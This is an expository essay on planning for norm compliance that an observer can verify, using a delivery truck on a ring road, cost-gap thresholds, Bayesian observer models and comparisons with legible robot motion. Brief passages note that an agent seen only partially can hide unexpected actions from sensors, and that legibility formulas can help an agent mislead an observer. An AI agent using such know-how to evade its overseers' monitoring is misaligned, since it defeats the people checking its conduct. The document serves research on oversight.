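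The truck's fifteen permissible plans contain near-copies too. One route at 7.2 passes both B3 and T twice, and it counts as four plans because the truck can send the notice on either visit to B3 and unload on either visit to T. If the observer counts permissible plans that follow the same route as one, the fifteen become eight and the probability of a breach rises from 0.047 to 0.056. A programmer could cause the same change by rewriting the list of actions. Probabilities like these can separate 0.9 from 0.05, but a threshold between 0.047 and 0.056 would depend on choices about how to list actions and count plans, which have nothing to do with the truck.

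### Who chooses ε?

The person who has to act on the observation should set the threshold, because she bears the loss from both kinds of mistake. Suppose the overseer can either leave the truck in service or withdraw it. Her loss is h if she leaves it in service after a breach, and f if she withdraws it when there was no breach. If the probability of a breach is P, she should leave the truck in service as long as P × h is no greater than (1 − P) × f. That holds when P is at most f/(f + h), so this fraction is her ε.

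The required gap then becomes δ = ln(h/f)/β. If a missed breach is about 32 times as bad as a needless withdrawal, ε is about 0.03. If C is a crowded square and the package might explode, the ratio could be in the thousands, and no sequence of notices on the ring would be enough. A depot manager who worries only about scratched paintwork would accept a much smaller gap. The truck's designer can't settle the ratio in advance for every customer, but can let customers enter how bad each error would be.

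The bound also covers only one trip, and the risk of a violation grows over many. Suppose the truck makes a hundred trips with two notices, and each trip leaves a probability of 0.018 that the truck broke the norm. If the observer treats the trips as independent, she should think it about 84 per cent likely that it did so at least once. To keep that figure at 3 per cent, each trip would need an ε of about 0.0003 and a gap of about 4, twice what the map allows. Independence is a strong assumption, because the same planner drives every time and the observer learns something about it over a hundred trips. But if she cares whether the truck *ever* carries the package through C, she needs to say so when she sets the threshold.

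### What if the truck has β wrong?

The β in these formulas describes how strongly the observer expects the truck to save costs, so the truck has to estimate β.

Some experience with estimating β comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train an AI system on people's choices between its outputs. They use the exponential model to infer what people value from those choices. With two outputs, the formula has the same S-shaped form as the one for two plans. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the commonly used version sets β to 1. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes a single fixed β as standard practice, and proposes adjusting β so that choices distorted by bias count for less.

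The survey also reports that developers can't determine β from choices alone. If a person picks the better option only slightly more often than the worse one, she may be careless, or the two options may be almost equally good. The developers need some cases in which they already know how good the options are. This is easier for the truck, because legs and notices have known costs. One could show the observer two roads of different lengths and ask how often she thinks a truck would take the longer one. If she answered 12 per cent for a difference of one leg, her β would be about 2.

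If the truck overestimates the observer's β, it can draw suspicion it didn't expect, and if it underestimates β, it can waste effort or fail to deliver. Suppose the observer's β is really 2 and ε is 0.03. If the truck assumes β = 4, it calculates a δ of 0.87 and would accept a plan with a gap of 1, if the map offered one. That plan would leave the observer with a probability of 0.12, well above ε. If the truck instead assumes β = 1, it calculates a δ of 3.48, finds no acceptable plan, and perhaps refuses the job, even though two notices would have satisfied the observer by the simple test.

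*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found a similar asymmetry in reward learning. The experiments simulated people with various levels of β and compared three approaches: fitting β, always setting it to 1, and using the true value. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because a learner that expects near-perfect choices draws drastic conclusions from a single mistake. A truck that mainly needs to avoid an unfounded accusation should likewise assume a β at the low end of what is plausible. If nothing passes at that value, the truck should still send both notices, since they cost only 0.2 and no other record on the map gives a larger gap.

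### Breaches by mistake

No value of β helps if the observer assumes a different sort of driver. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested what happens when a learner assumes the exponential model but the person is irrational in some other way. In random decision problems and a simulated driving task, assuming the wrong model did far more damage than the differences between types of irrationality did when the learner knew the type. In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid sees only a few steps ahead and goes for a nearby reward. A learner that assumes the exponential model concludes that the distant reward can't have been much better, but the person never noticed it.

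This is a serious objection to judging the truck by cost alone. The first forbidden trip in the list would be irrational for a truck that breaks rules to save fuel, but ordinary for one that took a wrong turn on leaving the depot, noticed, and went back. Suppose the observer believes that the truck always intends to comply but makes this mistake on one trip in fifty. Both the correct trip and the mistaken one end with notices from B2 and B3, so she is left with a 2 per cent probability of a breach, and making the detour to C more expensive doesn't reduce it. The cost test addresses deliberate cheating, but an observer worried about mistakes needs different evidence, such as the mileage.

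Cost also misdescribes a well-behaved agent in another way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that models of human choice should include people's reasons for acting, which the exponential model leaves out. Someone who keeps explosives out of a crowded square has a reason to avoid it and doesn't just regard it as a high-cost route. An observer who uses only the exponential model can't represent that reason, so she interprets the truck's behavior as if the norm had no influence on it.

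### Where the prior comes in

That last point concerns the observer's prior, the weights she gives to plans before she sees anything. In the calculations so far, a permissible and an impermissible plan of equal cost have equal weight. This makes her fairly suspicious from the start. Before any record arrives, she considers the forbidden trip D–C–T–C–D about seven times as likely as the silent permitted one, because the forbidden trip is one leg shorter.

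Trust is easy to add. Multiply the weight of every forbidden plan by a number r, which is below 1 for an observer who thinks the truck has some respect for the norm. The required gap becomes

δ = (ln((1 − ε)/ε) + ln r) / β

With r at 0.1, β at 2 and ε at 0.03, the required gap δ falls from 1.74 to 0.59. The trip with two notices then passes even if the observer counts trips of every length, because her probability of a breach is 0.0084 instead of 0.078. A little trust from the observer therefore helps the truck more than any extra notice could. But an observer with r at 10, who suspects that the truck prefers to break the norm, requires a gap of 2.89, and no trip on the map meets that requirement.

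In the most recent work on the problem, *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026) define mistrust as the probability that the observer gives to a breach, averaged over the policies (rules for what to do in each situation) that the agent might be following. "For simplicity", they assume that the observer finds all policies equally likely, but they allow any other prior. Under this assumption, the observer does not start out expecting the agent to keep costs down, much as when β = 0. The nearest equivalent on the ring is an observer who considers all nineteen plans up to 7.2 equally likely. After the same two notices, she would put the probability of a breach at 4 in 19, or 0.21.

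Rani and colleagues also set no ceiling like ε. A policy counts as signalling if it lowers mistrust on average from its starting level. An agent that lowers the observer's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 would qualify, but an overseer who stops anything above 0.03 would still stop it. The relative standard is easier to meet and makes more sense when the observer starts out very suspicious, but it doesn't settle whether the overseer should let the truck out tomorrow. Doing nothing would signal quite well by this standard, so the designer also sets a minimum value the agent must achieve on its task.

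The running example is a cleaning robot in a house with a safe. The owner of the house fears that the robot may be there to steal the valuables for its programmers. For her, a high cost gap is weak evidence that the robot is not following a forbidden plan. The extra legs that make such a plan look irrational to the depot manager would not deter a thief, who would accept a long detour to reach a full safe.

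## How is such a plan found, and what does it cost?

An observer who fears a thief will want a larger gap than one who fears only shortcuts. Once she has chosen δ, the truck's planner has to find a trip that reaches it, and Grastien and colleagues do this by repeating their cost test in a loop:

1. Find the cheapest permissible plan.
2. Find the cheapest impermissible plan that would leave the same record.
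3. If the impermissible plan costs more by at least δ, return the permissible one.
4. Otherwise forbid that record and start again.

When a plan fails, the planner rules out every plan with the same record. This excludes no acceptable plan, because all permissible plans with that record have the same lowest-cost forbidden match. The lowest-cost permissible plan therefore has the largest gap, and if it fails, the others fail too. Because the planner tries records in order of cost, the first plan that passes is the lowest-cost acceptable plan.

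The loop would also work with the probability bound, since the observer's probability depends only on the record. But the second step would then have to weigh all the matching plans, while ordinary planning programs are built to find just one good plan.

### Writing the norm and the record into a planning problem

Such a program needs a list of facts that can be true or false, a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has a cost, conditions that must hold beforehand, and facts that it changes. In the truck example, the facts describe where the truck is and whether the package is on board.

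To include the norm, the designer can add the fact "norm broken", which is false at the start. Driving into C with the package makes it true, and no action makes it false again. The goal in the first step is to deliver the package and return with this fact still false. The second step has the same goal, except that the fact must be true.

Some norms require the planner to keep track of more. *Planning in a Normative System* formalises norms both as rules about actions in a given context and as rules about sequences of states. The rule about C is of the first kind, and a rule that a truck must be washed between carrying chemicals and carrying food is of the second. The paper writes sequence rules in linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" or "not until". It also considers agents that may break a norm and bear the loss, but in the loop no saving can justify a breach.

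In the second step, the forbidden plan must also leave the same record. Ramírez and Geffner handle observations by adding them to the goal, and a counter does this for the truck. Suppose the record is "B2, then B3". The counter starts at 0. The truck can send a notice from B2 only when the counter is at 0, and sending it raises the counter to 1. It can send a notice from B3 only when the counter is at 1, and sending that raises the counter to 2. The goal requires the counter to be at 2. The planner can send the truck anywhere between notices, but it can't drop a notice, add one or change the order.

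The designer forbids a record by adding facts to the planning problem that track whether the notices so far still agree with that record, and by requiring that the notices differ from it by the end. Every rejected record adds more of these facts, so the problem grows with each round.

### The truck with a threshold of 1

On the ring road from D through B2, B3, T and C back to D, each leg costs 1 and each notice costs 0.1. With δ = 1, the loop takes four rounds.

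The planner first tries the silent trip, finds a gap of −1 and forbids the empty record. The lowest-cost remaining trips send one notice. Suppose the planner first tries the one with a notice from B2. The reversed trip, which takes the package through C, produces the same record at the same cost, so the planner forbids that record too. In the third round, it tries a notice from B3 alone and forbids that record for the same reason. In the fourth, it tries a trip with both notices, finds a gap of 2 and returns that trip, which has a cost of 5.2.

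The norm raises the cost of the delivery from 4 to 5, and showing that the truck complied adds another 0.2.

Any threshold δ above 0 and up to 2 leads to the same trip, which costs 5.2, so a manager can raise δ from 0.5 to 1.5 without adding to the truck's costs. No trip, however costly, meets a threshold above 2.

Planners usually take longer to find the lowest-cost plan than a fairly low-cost one, but settling for the latter is dangerous in the second step. If the planner overlooks the lowest-cost forbidden trip and returns a costlier one, the gap looks too large and the truck may carry out an ambiguous plan. A mistake in the first step makes the gap look too small, so the truck may take a costlier trip than necessary or discard a good record, but it won't accept a bad one. The second step can be safely shortened because the planner only has to rule out forbidden trips that cost less than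 the truck's own trip plus δ, which is 6.2 in the fourth round.

### Why the general problem is so hard

Four rounds take a computer very little time, but the problem gets much harder with more places, packages and rules. Grastien and colleagues state that deciding whether an acceptable plan exists is EXPSPACE-hard. This means that every problem in the class EXPSPACE can be efficiently translated into this one, so it is at least as hard as any of them. EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most exponentially with the length of the problem's description, however long the computation takes.

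Planning is easier in the ordinary case, where the agent knows the starting situation and each action has only one outcome. Deciding whether a plan exists then takes memory that grows only polynomially, for example with the square of the problem's length. In *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, Haslum and Jonsson (1999) cite that result and then study an agent with no sensors, whose actions can have several outcomes of unknown likelihood. The agent needs a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal whatever happens. Haslum and Jonsson prove that deciding whether such a sequence exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponentially growing memory.

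The poster gives no proof of its result, but the proof by Haslum and Jonsson suggests where the difficulty lies. It starts from patterns of letters. For example, the pattern "either aa or bb, twice" matches aaaa, aabb, bbaa and bbbb. Earlier work had shown that deciding whether a pattern matches every possible string is EXPSPACE-complete if the pattern can contain large repeat counts written in a few digits. Haslum and Jonsson turn each letter into an action, and the different ways of matching a string to the pattern into the uncertain outcomes. The agent then has a plan exactly when some string doesn't match the pattern.

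Just as the sensorless agent has to allow for everything that might happen to it, the truck's planner has to allow for everything the truck might have done, as far as the depot can tell. The planner builds a record notice by notice and looks for one that no cheap forbidden trip could also produce.

Both therefore have to keep track of many situations at once. With 30 true-or-false facts, a planner needs 30 bits to store one situation, but about a billion bits to mark which situations are still possible. After a notice from B2, the observer on the ring has only four situations to consider, because the package is either on board or delivered and the norm is either broken or not. Each additional package that the depot can't see can double that number. The planner also has to know the lowest cost of reaching each situation.

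Choosing the record makes the problem hard. Given a permissible trip with a short record, the planner can check the trip by solving one ordinary planning problem. Each round of the loop is therefore relatively easy, but there may be an enormous number of them.

The hardness result is about the worst case, which a designer can avoid by limiting the length of plans. Haslum and Jonsson show that polynomial memory is enough if the sensorless agent's plan can be no longer than some polynomial in the size of the problem. The computer writes down a candidate plan and checks its possible outcomes one at a time, reusing the same memory. This also works for the truck if every action has some minimum cost, since a limit on the cost of the truck's trip then limits the length of any forbidden trip that could cost less.

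Another option is to choose from a fixed list of routes instead of planning each trip from scratch. *Planning in a Normative System* describes planning from scratch as more flexible but more demanding, and says that working out the normative consequences of the resulting plans is much harder still. A depot with a dozen standard routes could calculate the gap for each one overnight. It would still need a general planner for the second step, because a truck that breaks the norm doesn't have to keep to the standard routes.

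The abstract and poster for the 2021 paper by Grastien and colleagues don't show how well the loop works in practice. The abstract mentions "preliminary experimental results", but neither includes the test problems, their sizes or the run times. The full text isn't openly available, and the copy at the Australian National University is under embargo until the end of 2099.

The closest evidence concerns the second step, in which the planner looks for a matching forbidden trip. In *Diagnosis As Planning*, Haslum and Grastien worked on the same kind of task, looking for system behaviour that would explain a given set of observations. They translated it into an ordinary planning problem and tried several types of planner on two realistic cases. Some techniques looked promising, but overall the planners of the time were far from practical. Planners may have improved since then, but the loop has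 to solve such a problem in every round.

### When the search doesn't end

If an acceptable plan exists, the loop will normally find it, because only a limited number of records have a lower cost. If none exists, the loop may run forever. With δ at 2.5 on the ring, the planner rejects the two-notice trip and moves on to trips at 6.2, then 6.3. The truck can always produce a longer record by driving further, so the planner never runs out of candidates, but none of them can pass.

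Free actions can cause the same trouble even when an acceptable plan exists. Suppose notices cost nothing and the truck can send any number of them from one place. Sending one, two, three or more notices from B2 produces a different record each time, but the trip still costs 5 and the reversed trip matches every record. The planner might try these forever and never reach the trip with notices from B2 and B3. Giving each notice even a tiny cost prevents this.

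In theory, the planner could use a limit on plan length to decide when to give up. Haslum and Jonsson prove that if their sensorless agent has a plan, it has one of at most 2^(2^n) steps, where n is the number of facts. With ten facts, that number has 309 digits, so a similar limit for the truck would be of no practical use. A budget is better. If the manager won't pay more than 6 for a delivery, the loop stops after four rejections, because the next candidate costs 6.2.

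The poster doesn't cover what the truck should do then. Benn and Grastien say their constraint can be adjusted to different attitudes to risk, which suggests lowering δ. But the truck shouldn't do this on its own, because the manager may be relying on the threshold when she decides not to send anyone to watch C. The truck should tell her before it leaves that the best it can offer is a gap of 2 at a cost of 5.2. The planner already has these figures, since it calculated a gap for every record it rejected. She can then accept the trip, post somebody at C or cancel the delivery. If the truck can't reach her, the decision depends on the load. It seems reasonable to deliver urgent medicine with the clearest record available, and to leave explosives at the depot until she answers.

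### Changing the sensors or the norm

If no trip on the map is good enough, the designer can change what the depot receives. Adding places to send notices from wouldn't rule out a silent detour into C at the start, but automatic notices would help a little. If every visit to B2 and B3 triggered a notice, two of the four lowest-cost forbidden trips would no longer match what the depot receives, because they pass through these places too often. At β = 2, counting trips up to a cost of 7.2, the probability the observer assigns to a breach would fall from 0.047 to 0.034, although the gap would still be 2.

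Keeping the notices in order matters more. If the depot received the same two notices shuffled, the reversed trip would match them and the gap would fall from 2 to 0.

A sensor at C helps more than any notice. The table shows the cheapest trip that passes when δ is 1, for various arrangements on the ring. The gate records every truck that enters C, and its entries are kept with the notices in one ordered record. The scale also records whether the truck is loaded.

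| Norm | Sensor at C | Notices the truck sends | Cost of the trip | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entry to C with the package | none | B2, then B3 | 5.2 | 2 |
| No entry to C with the package | gate | B3 | 5.1 | 3 |
| No entry to C with the package | scale | none | 5 | no forbidden trip matches |
| No entry to C at all | none | B2 on the way out and back | 6.2 | 1 |
| No entry to C at all | gate | none | 6 | no forbidden trip matches |

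With the gate, a truck that breaks the norm and still matches the record can enter C only once, after its notice from B3. It has to drive past T with the package, go into C, turn back to unload at T and return by the long road. This route takes eight legs. The gap of 3 is enough even for the manager who wanted 2.5.

The scale makes notices unnecessary, which saves 0.2 units of cost per trip. If one unit is a euro and the scale costs 1,000 euros, it pays for itself after 5,000 deliveries. A manager who needs certainty might buy it much sooner.

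In the last two rows, a simpler norm keeps trucks out of C altogether. Without a sensor at C, this makes things worse. The truck has to take the long road both ways, and the trip home through C, which used to be allowed, becomes one more forbidden trip that its record might match. With the gate, an empty log proves that the truck complied, because any entry is a breach. The depot then doesn't need a scale, but each delivery takes one extra leg.

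A norm is easy to check if, whenever two plans leave the same record, it permits both or forbids both. The monitor in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* relies on this when it reports a violation without identifying which of several forbidden moves a robot made. A designer can write a norm with this property by basing it only on differences the sensors can detect. She may not be able to change a traffic law, but the depot can add its own stricter rule that keeps its trucks out of C even when the law would let them through.

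## How does this differ from legible and transparent robot behaviour?

The truck on the ring sends two notices because of what the depot will conclude from them. Roboticists were already planning movements in this way when Benn and Grastien wrote about norms, but they wanted the observer to work out where the robot was going, because a person working beside a robot needs to know this. Behaviour that lets her work it out early and correctly is *legible*. Legibility and acceptability share most of their mathematics, but a robot can be perfectly legible while it breaks a norm, and it can prove that it kept to a norm without revealing what it was doing.

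### Guessing the goal from half a movement

A robot arm is *predictable* if it moves as an observer who knows its goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can soon infer it correctly from the part of the movement she has seen. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) models both the expectation and the inference on the principle that a rational agent acts efficiently, much as Ramírez and Geffner had done for plans.

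For each possible goal, the observer works out how much effort the arm would have wasted by now if that were its goal:

waste = cost so far + least cost from here to the goal − least cost from the start to the goal

She then gives each goal a probability proportional to P(goal) × exp(−waste), where P(goal) is how likely she thought the goal was before the arm moved. The legibility score of a movement is the average probability she gives the true goal from start to finish, with early moments counting for more.

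Suppose two cups stand four units in front of a robot's hand, one a unit to the left of the centre line and the other a unit to the right. The robot wants the right-hand cup. It can reach straight for it, or it can first move diagonally until it is directly in front of that cup and then go forward. If the observer starts out with no preference between the cups, and cost is simply distance, the formula gives these probabilities for the right-hand cup:

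| Distance covered towards the cups | Straight reach | Diagonal, then forward |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| a half | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| three quarters | 0.73 | 0.77 |

With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for these moments, the straight reach scores 0.59 and the other 0.68. The second movement is therefore more legible, but it is less predictable because it is 7 per cent longer and not what an observer who knew the goal would expect. Dragan and colleagues report that their experiments with people confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict.

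The formula sets no limit on exaggeration. If the hand swings three units to the right before turning back, the probability after a quarter of the distance rises to 0.80, but the path is 64 per cent longer than the straight one. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, added a limit to keep movements from becoming too surprising, and tested it on people with no experience of robots. Legibility increased within the limit, but movements beyond it confused people and made them less confident that they knew what the robot intended. So the formula describes observers well only while the movement remains fairly ordinary. A truck that drives strange loops to widen its cost gap might have the same problem, since an observer who can't make sense of a trip may not reason about its cost at all.

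Within that limit, legible motion has a practical benefit. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had people work alongside a robot and found that legible motion made the collaboration more fluent.

### Transparent plans and j-legible plans

A robot arm moves continuously, but many robots carry out separate actions in sequence, such as loading a crate or driving to the next stop. In 2018 MacNally and colleagues proposed *transparent planning* for such agents. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, explain that MacNally and colleagues modelled how different ways of choosing actions change an observer's beliefs about the agent's goal, so that an agent with no other channel can communicate its goal through its actions. Persiani and Hellström treat transparent planning and legible planning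 as the same thing.

They also point out that MacNally and colleagues gave the agent and the observer the same model of the task. In practice, the agent has to estimate how the observer thinks the agent works, which Persiani and Hellström call a second-order theory of mind. The truck had to make this kind of estimate when it guessed its observer's β.

A year later, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati dealt with an observer who sees only part of what happens and judges after the agent has finished, like the depot. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, give the definition. The observer knows the starting situation, what the agent can do, and a list of candidate goals that includes the true one. After each observation she updates the set of situations that the agent could be in. A plan is *j-legible* if it reaches the agent's true goal and

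|{G ∈ 𝒢 : some s in b satisfies G}| ≤ j

where 𝒢 is the list of candidate goals, b is the set of situations still possible after the last observation, and s is one of those situations. In other words, at most j goals remain possible. If j is 1, the observer knows the goal for certain. Cost and probability play no part, so a goal stays on the list even if only an absurd plan could have reached it.

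The book's example is a port where a robot has to load a sensitive crate onto a ship and take in new cargo. The supervisor knows the initial inventory. From her sensors, she can tell whether the robot loaded or received something, but not what. If the robot loads first, she can work out from the inventory which crate is on the ship. If it takes in the new cargo first, the crate on the ship could be one of the new ones. Both plans take the same effort, so here the order of the actions makes the goal clear without extra work, much as the order of the notices does for the truck.

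The same book also considers an observer who knows the goal but not the plan, as at the depot. A *plan-legible* robot tries to leave a record that fits only plans with similar actions, so that the observer can guess roughly what it did. In the book's example, a robot must pick up a medkit and take it to a victim, and the observer can tell only how many steps the robot has taken. The robot chooses a medkit that it can reach by only two short paths, because many short paths lead to the other medkit.

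This comes close to what the truck needs, but similarity is the wrong standard for judging whether it kept a norm. On the ring, the permitted trip D–B2–B3–T–C–D looks the same to the observer as the forbidden trip D–B2–B3–T–C–T–C–D, in which the truck drives past T, enters C with the package and goes back to unload. Counting notices and unloading, the permitted trip contains eight of the forbidden trip's nine different actions. By the standard of plan legibility, an observer who can't tell these trips apart has a very good idea of what the truck did, even though she doesn't know whether it broke the norm.

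### Where the terms belong

By the end of the decade, researchers were using several of these words for the same idea, and sometimes one word for different ideas. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019) sorted the terms by what the observer is trying to work out. Its scheme doesn't include norms, so the last row of this table is an addition.

| Behaviour | What the observer can tell | Question about the truck |
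|---|---|---|
| Explicable | whether the plan is what she expected | Did it drive the way I thought it would? |
| Predictable | how the agent will continue | It has reached B2. Where will it go next? |
| Legible, or transparent | which goal the agent is pursuing | Is the package for T or for somebody else? |
| Acceptable | whether the agent kept to the norm | Was the truck empty whenever it entered C? |

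An explicable plan need not be predictable. If a robot can reach its goal by several equally short routes, an observer who expects a short route won't be surprised by any of them, but she can't tell in advance which one the robot will take. Conversely, a strange first move may leave the robot only one way to continue, so the observer can easily predict the rest of the plan even though she would never have expected the plan as a whole.

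Explicability can even favour breaking a norm. Suppose the depot has a new manager who knows the map but not the rule about C. She expects the truck to take the short road both ways, which the rule forbids, so the permitted trip puzzles her. Once she learns the rule and assumes that the truck will follow it, the permitted trip becomes the explicable one. So explicable behaviour conforms to a norm only if the observer expects the agent to conform.

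Limited observation makes this worse. Chakraborti and colleagues note that an agent whose observer sees only part of the plan can remain explicable by hiding its unexpected actions from the observer. That may be harmless if the unexpected action is an awkward turn, but a truck that applied the same method to a norm would break the norm where there are no sensors.

They also suspect that explicable behaviour will matter less over time, because people get used to an agent's quirks. But familiarity may make it harder for an agent to show that it keeps to norms. A manager who is used to odd detours no longer finds a costly trip implausible, which amounts to a lower β, so the truck needs a larger cost gap.

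### Disclosing how the robot decides

In robot ethics, *transparency* usually means that the robot or its maker discloses how it makes decisions. This is easy to confuse with acting in a way that a person can understand. Persiani and Hellström begin with the demand that AI systems be transparent in their decision-making, then interpret it as a demand for plans that a person can understand. But a company could publish the truck's entire planning program while the truck still left a single notice from B1 that fits two trips. An arm run by a secret program could also reach for a cup in a way that anybody can follow.

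The observer learns what the agent would do from disclosure, and what it did from a record. If an inspector has verified that the truck's planner rejects every plan that takes the package through C, the manager has reason to trust even a trip without notices. The inspection lowers r, the weight that her prior gives to forbidden plans compared with permissible ones. Notices would still be useful, because the truck could take a wrong turn, have an error in its map, or be running a different program today.

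A robot can also disclose just the part that the observer has wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues describe *model reconciliation*, in which the robot explains how its model of the task differs from the person's until its plan makes sense to her. The truck could tell the new manager about the rule, and she would then understand why a truck that follows it would take the long road. But the explanation wouldn't prove that this truck had followed the rule.

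### Sorting plans by goal or by permissibility

Legibility depends on whether the observation narrows the possible plans to those that achieve one particular goal. For acceptability, plans are grouped by whether they break a norm. Plans with the same goal can differ in whether they break a norm, and plans that all keep to the norms can have different goals, as the ring example shows.

If the depot knows the package is for T, there is only one candidate goal, so every trip that delivers the package and returns is 1-legible. This includes D–C–T–C–D, which takes the package through C. These trips are as legible as possible, but their legibility doesn't show whether they comply with the norm.

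Suppose the depot doesn't know whether the package is for T or for a customer at B3. With a gate at C, a truck that takes the long road both ways and sends no notices leaves an empty record, which proves that it kept to the norm. But the record is consistent with a delivery to either address, so the trip is 2-legible but not 1-legible. A customer who values privacy might prefer that the depot can't tell where the truck unloaded.

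The two differ in the question they address, though a planner can use much of the same machinery for both. Sreedharan and colleagues define legibility broadly enough to cover uncertainty about anything in the robot's model of its task. One could therefore list two "goals" for the truck, one to deliver and return while keeping the norm and the other to do so while breaking it. A permissible plan that is 1-legible for this list passes the strict test that no trip on the original ring could pass.

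Chakraborti and colleagues suggest another generalisation that would work here. The planner could weight the goals or plans that remain possible by how much the observer cares about each, instead of counting them. If she cares only about breaches, the permissible plans have zero weight, and the planner tries to reduce the total weight of the forbidden plans that remain possible.

Even then, the planner can't use the robot arm formula unchanged, because that formula measures waste relative to the most efficient way of reaching each goal. If the two "goals" are equally likely at the start, the formula gives a much lower probability of a breach at β = 2 than the earlier calculation with one plan of each kind.

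| Notices sent | Earlier observer | Observer who uses the goal formula |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| B2 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| B2, then B3 | 0.018 | 0.0025 |

The earlier observer treats the leg that a breach saves as a reason to suspect a breach, while the goal formula subtracts that saving. Subtracting it makes sense for cups, because people rarely want a cup just because it is nearer. But a truck might break the norm in order to save a leg, so a designer who borrows the formula has to account for that incentive by giving the breach a higher prior probability.

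A legible agent may still break the norm. A truck that drives straight into C with the package on board and sends a notice from there makes its "goal" clear. Legibility requires only that the observer's conclusion be true, while acceptability also requires the observer to conclude that the agent kept to the norm. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) also shows how the formulas for legibility can serve an agent that wants its observer to draw a false conclusion.

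The two also differ in what the observer has to remember. In the formula for the cups, the cost so far is the same for both cups, so it cancels out and only the hand's present position matters. Bernardini, Fagnani and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing pathfinding for goal legibility and recognition in cooperative partially observable environments*, report a similar result by Masters and Sardina for agents that travel along routes. An observer who knows only where such an agent started and where it is now can rank its possible goals in the same order as Ramírez and Geffner's method. Those two positions are not enough to check the norm about C. A truck that is back at D with an empty hold may or may not have broken the norm, depending entirely on where it has been.

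### Judging during the trip or afterwards

An observer usually needs to know an agent's goal while the agent is still moving. Someone who wants to pick up the other cup has to know early which one the robot is reaching for, so the legibility score gives more weight to early moments. Once the robot has finished, she can often see which cup it took. Chakraborti and colleagues likewise say that legibility is more useful during execution, since the final state may reveal the goal.

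The final state doesn't show whether the agent kept to the norm about C, so signalling compliance can still be worth the effort even when nobody reads the signal until the job is over.

An overseer who wants to intervene needs evidence of compliance while the robot is still acting. A robot can reveal its goal with its first move, but it can't prove so early that it will keep to a prohibition. If the depot received the notices from B2 and B3 immediately instead of at the end, the manager would know that the truck had taken the long road, and she could probably guess that it was going to T. But the truck could still drive past T and into C with the package. A breach would remain possible until the truck had unloaded, and to know that it had complied, she would also have to be sure that it hadn't entered C earlier.

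The two approaches also choose differently among plans that achieve the agent's goal. Legible planning usually looks for the clearest plan, whereas Grastien and colleagues look for the most efficient plan that is permissible and clear enough. Persiani and Hellström ran their legible planner on several standard planning problems and found that clearer plans were generally less efficient, though some problems left more room for clarity than others. They had to add a term to the formula to keep the planner from giving up too much efficiency. A threshold such as δ also limits this loss, because the planner gives up only as much efficiency as it needs to reach the threshold.

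A planner that must meet a threshold may also find no plan. If the task is possible, there is always a clearest plan, and for a robot handing somebody a cup, that plan is nearly always clear enough. The search for a j-legible plan can fail, as the truck's can, because a designer who sets j at 1 accepts that there may be no solution.

### What diners could tell from their seats

All of this assumes that people draw roughly the inferences that the formulas predict. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni tested this assumption in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, with observers who couldn't see everything. A robot waiter crosses a simulated restaurant to one of two tables, and a diner tries to tell whether it is coming to hers. The original legibility score rewards clear movements near the start of the path, which don't help a diner facing the other way.

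Taylor and colleagues therefore multiplied the probability of the true goal at each moment by how visible the robot was. Visibility is 1 at the centre of the diner's gaze and falls evenly to 0 at the edges of a 120-degree field of view. They placed five observers, A to E, around one table, each facing a different way, and selected a path for each observer, plus a baseline path that ignored the observers' limited view. The 60 videos showed six paths to each of two tables from each of the five seats.

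Three hundred people watched all 60 online. They moved a slider to show how confident they were that the robot was heading for one table or the other, and each video played only while they held the slider. The main measures were their average confidence in the correct table and the length of the final stretch in which they had the right answer and no longer wavered. These are the results when the robot was coming to the observer's own table:

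| Observer | Baseline path in view | Path chosen for that observer in view | Did the chosen path help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% of the time | 43% | yes |
| B | 29% | 50% | yes |
| C | 32% | 59% | yes |
| D | 41% | 100% | no |
| E | 100% | 100% | no |

The chosen path more than doubled the time that the robot was in observer D's view, but people in that seat were no better at telling where it was going. D could already see the beginning of the baseline path, where the robot's movements were most exaggerated, and that was probably enough. What D saw mattered more than how much D saw, as with the notices on the ring, where two in order are worth more than any number from one place.

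The chosen path also had a drawback for some of the observers it helped. When the robot was heading to their own table, observers A and B changed from sure to unsure more often than with the baseline path. The average rose from 0.34 to 0.59 times per video for A, and from 0.38 to 0.81 for B. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a sharp turn made people think the robot was going to pass them, although by the formula their table remained the more likely goal throughout.

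When asked how they had worked out which table the robot was approaching, 158 participants mentioned its direction of movement and 92 its eyes or where it was looking. Only 63 mentioned its distance from the tables, which is closest to the cost-based reasoning in the formula. These counts are weak evidence on their own, because people may not know how they reach their judgements. But together with the confusion at the turns, they suggest that people rely on simpler cues than cost when they have them.

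That matters for the truck, because its cost test assumes an observer who compares the lengths of trips. The depot manager sees only place names on a list, not eyes or turns, so she may have to reason about routes after all. Or she may follow a cue such as "B2 came first, so it took the long road". On the ring, that cue gives her the right answer after a permitted trip, but she would also apply it to the truck that drove past T and into C. The model fits computer planners better than people, because planners can compare costs as the formula requires.

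A path chosen for one observer often served the others less well, at least when the robot was going to the other table. Signals of compliance may have the same problem when several people have a stake in the norm. The depot manager can read the notices from B2 and B3, but someone who lives near C sees only a truck coming through the square and can't tell whether it is loaded.

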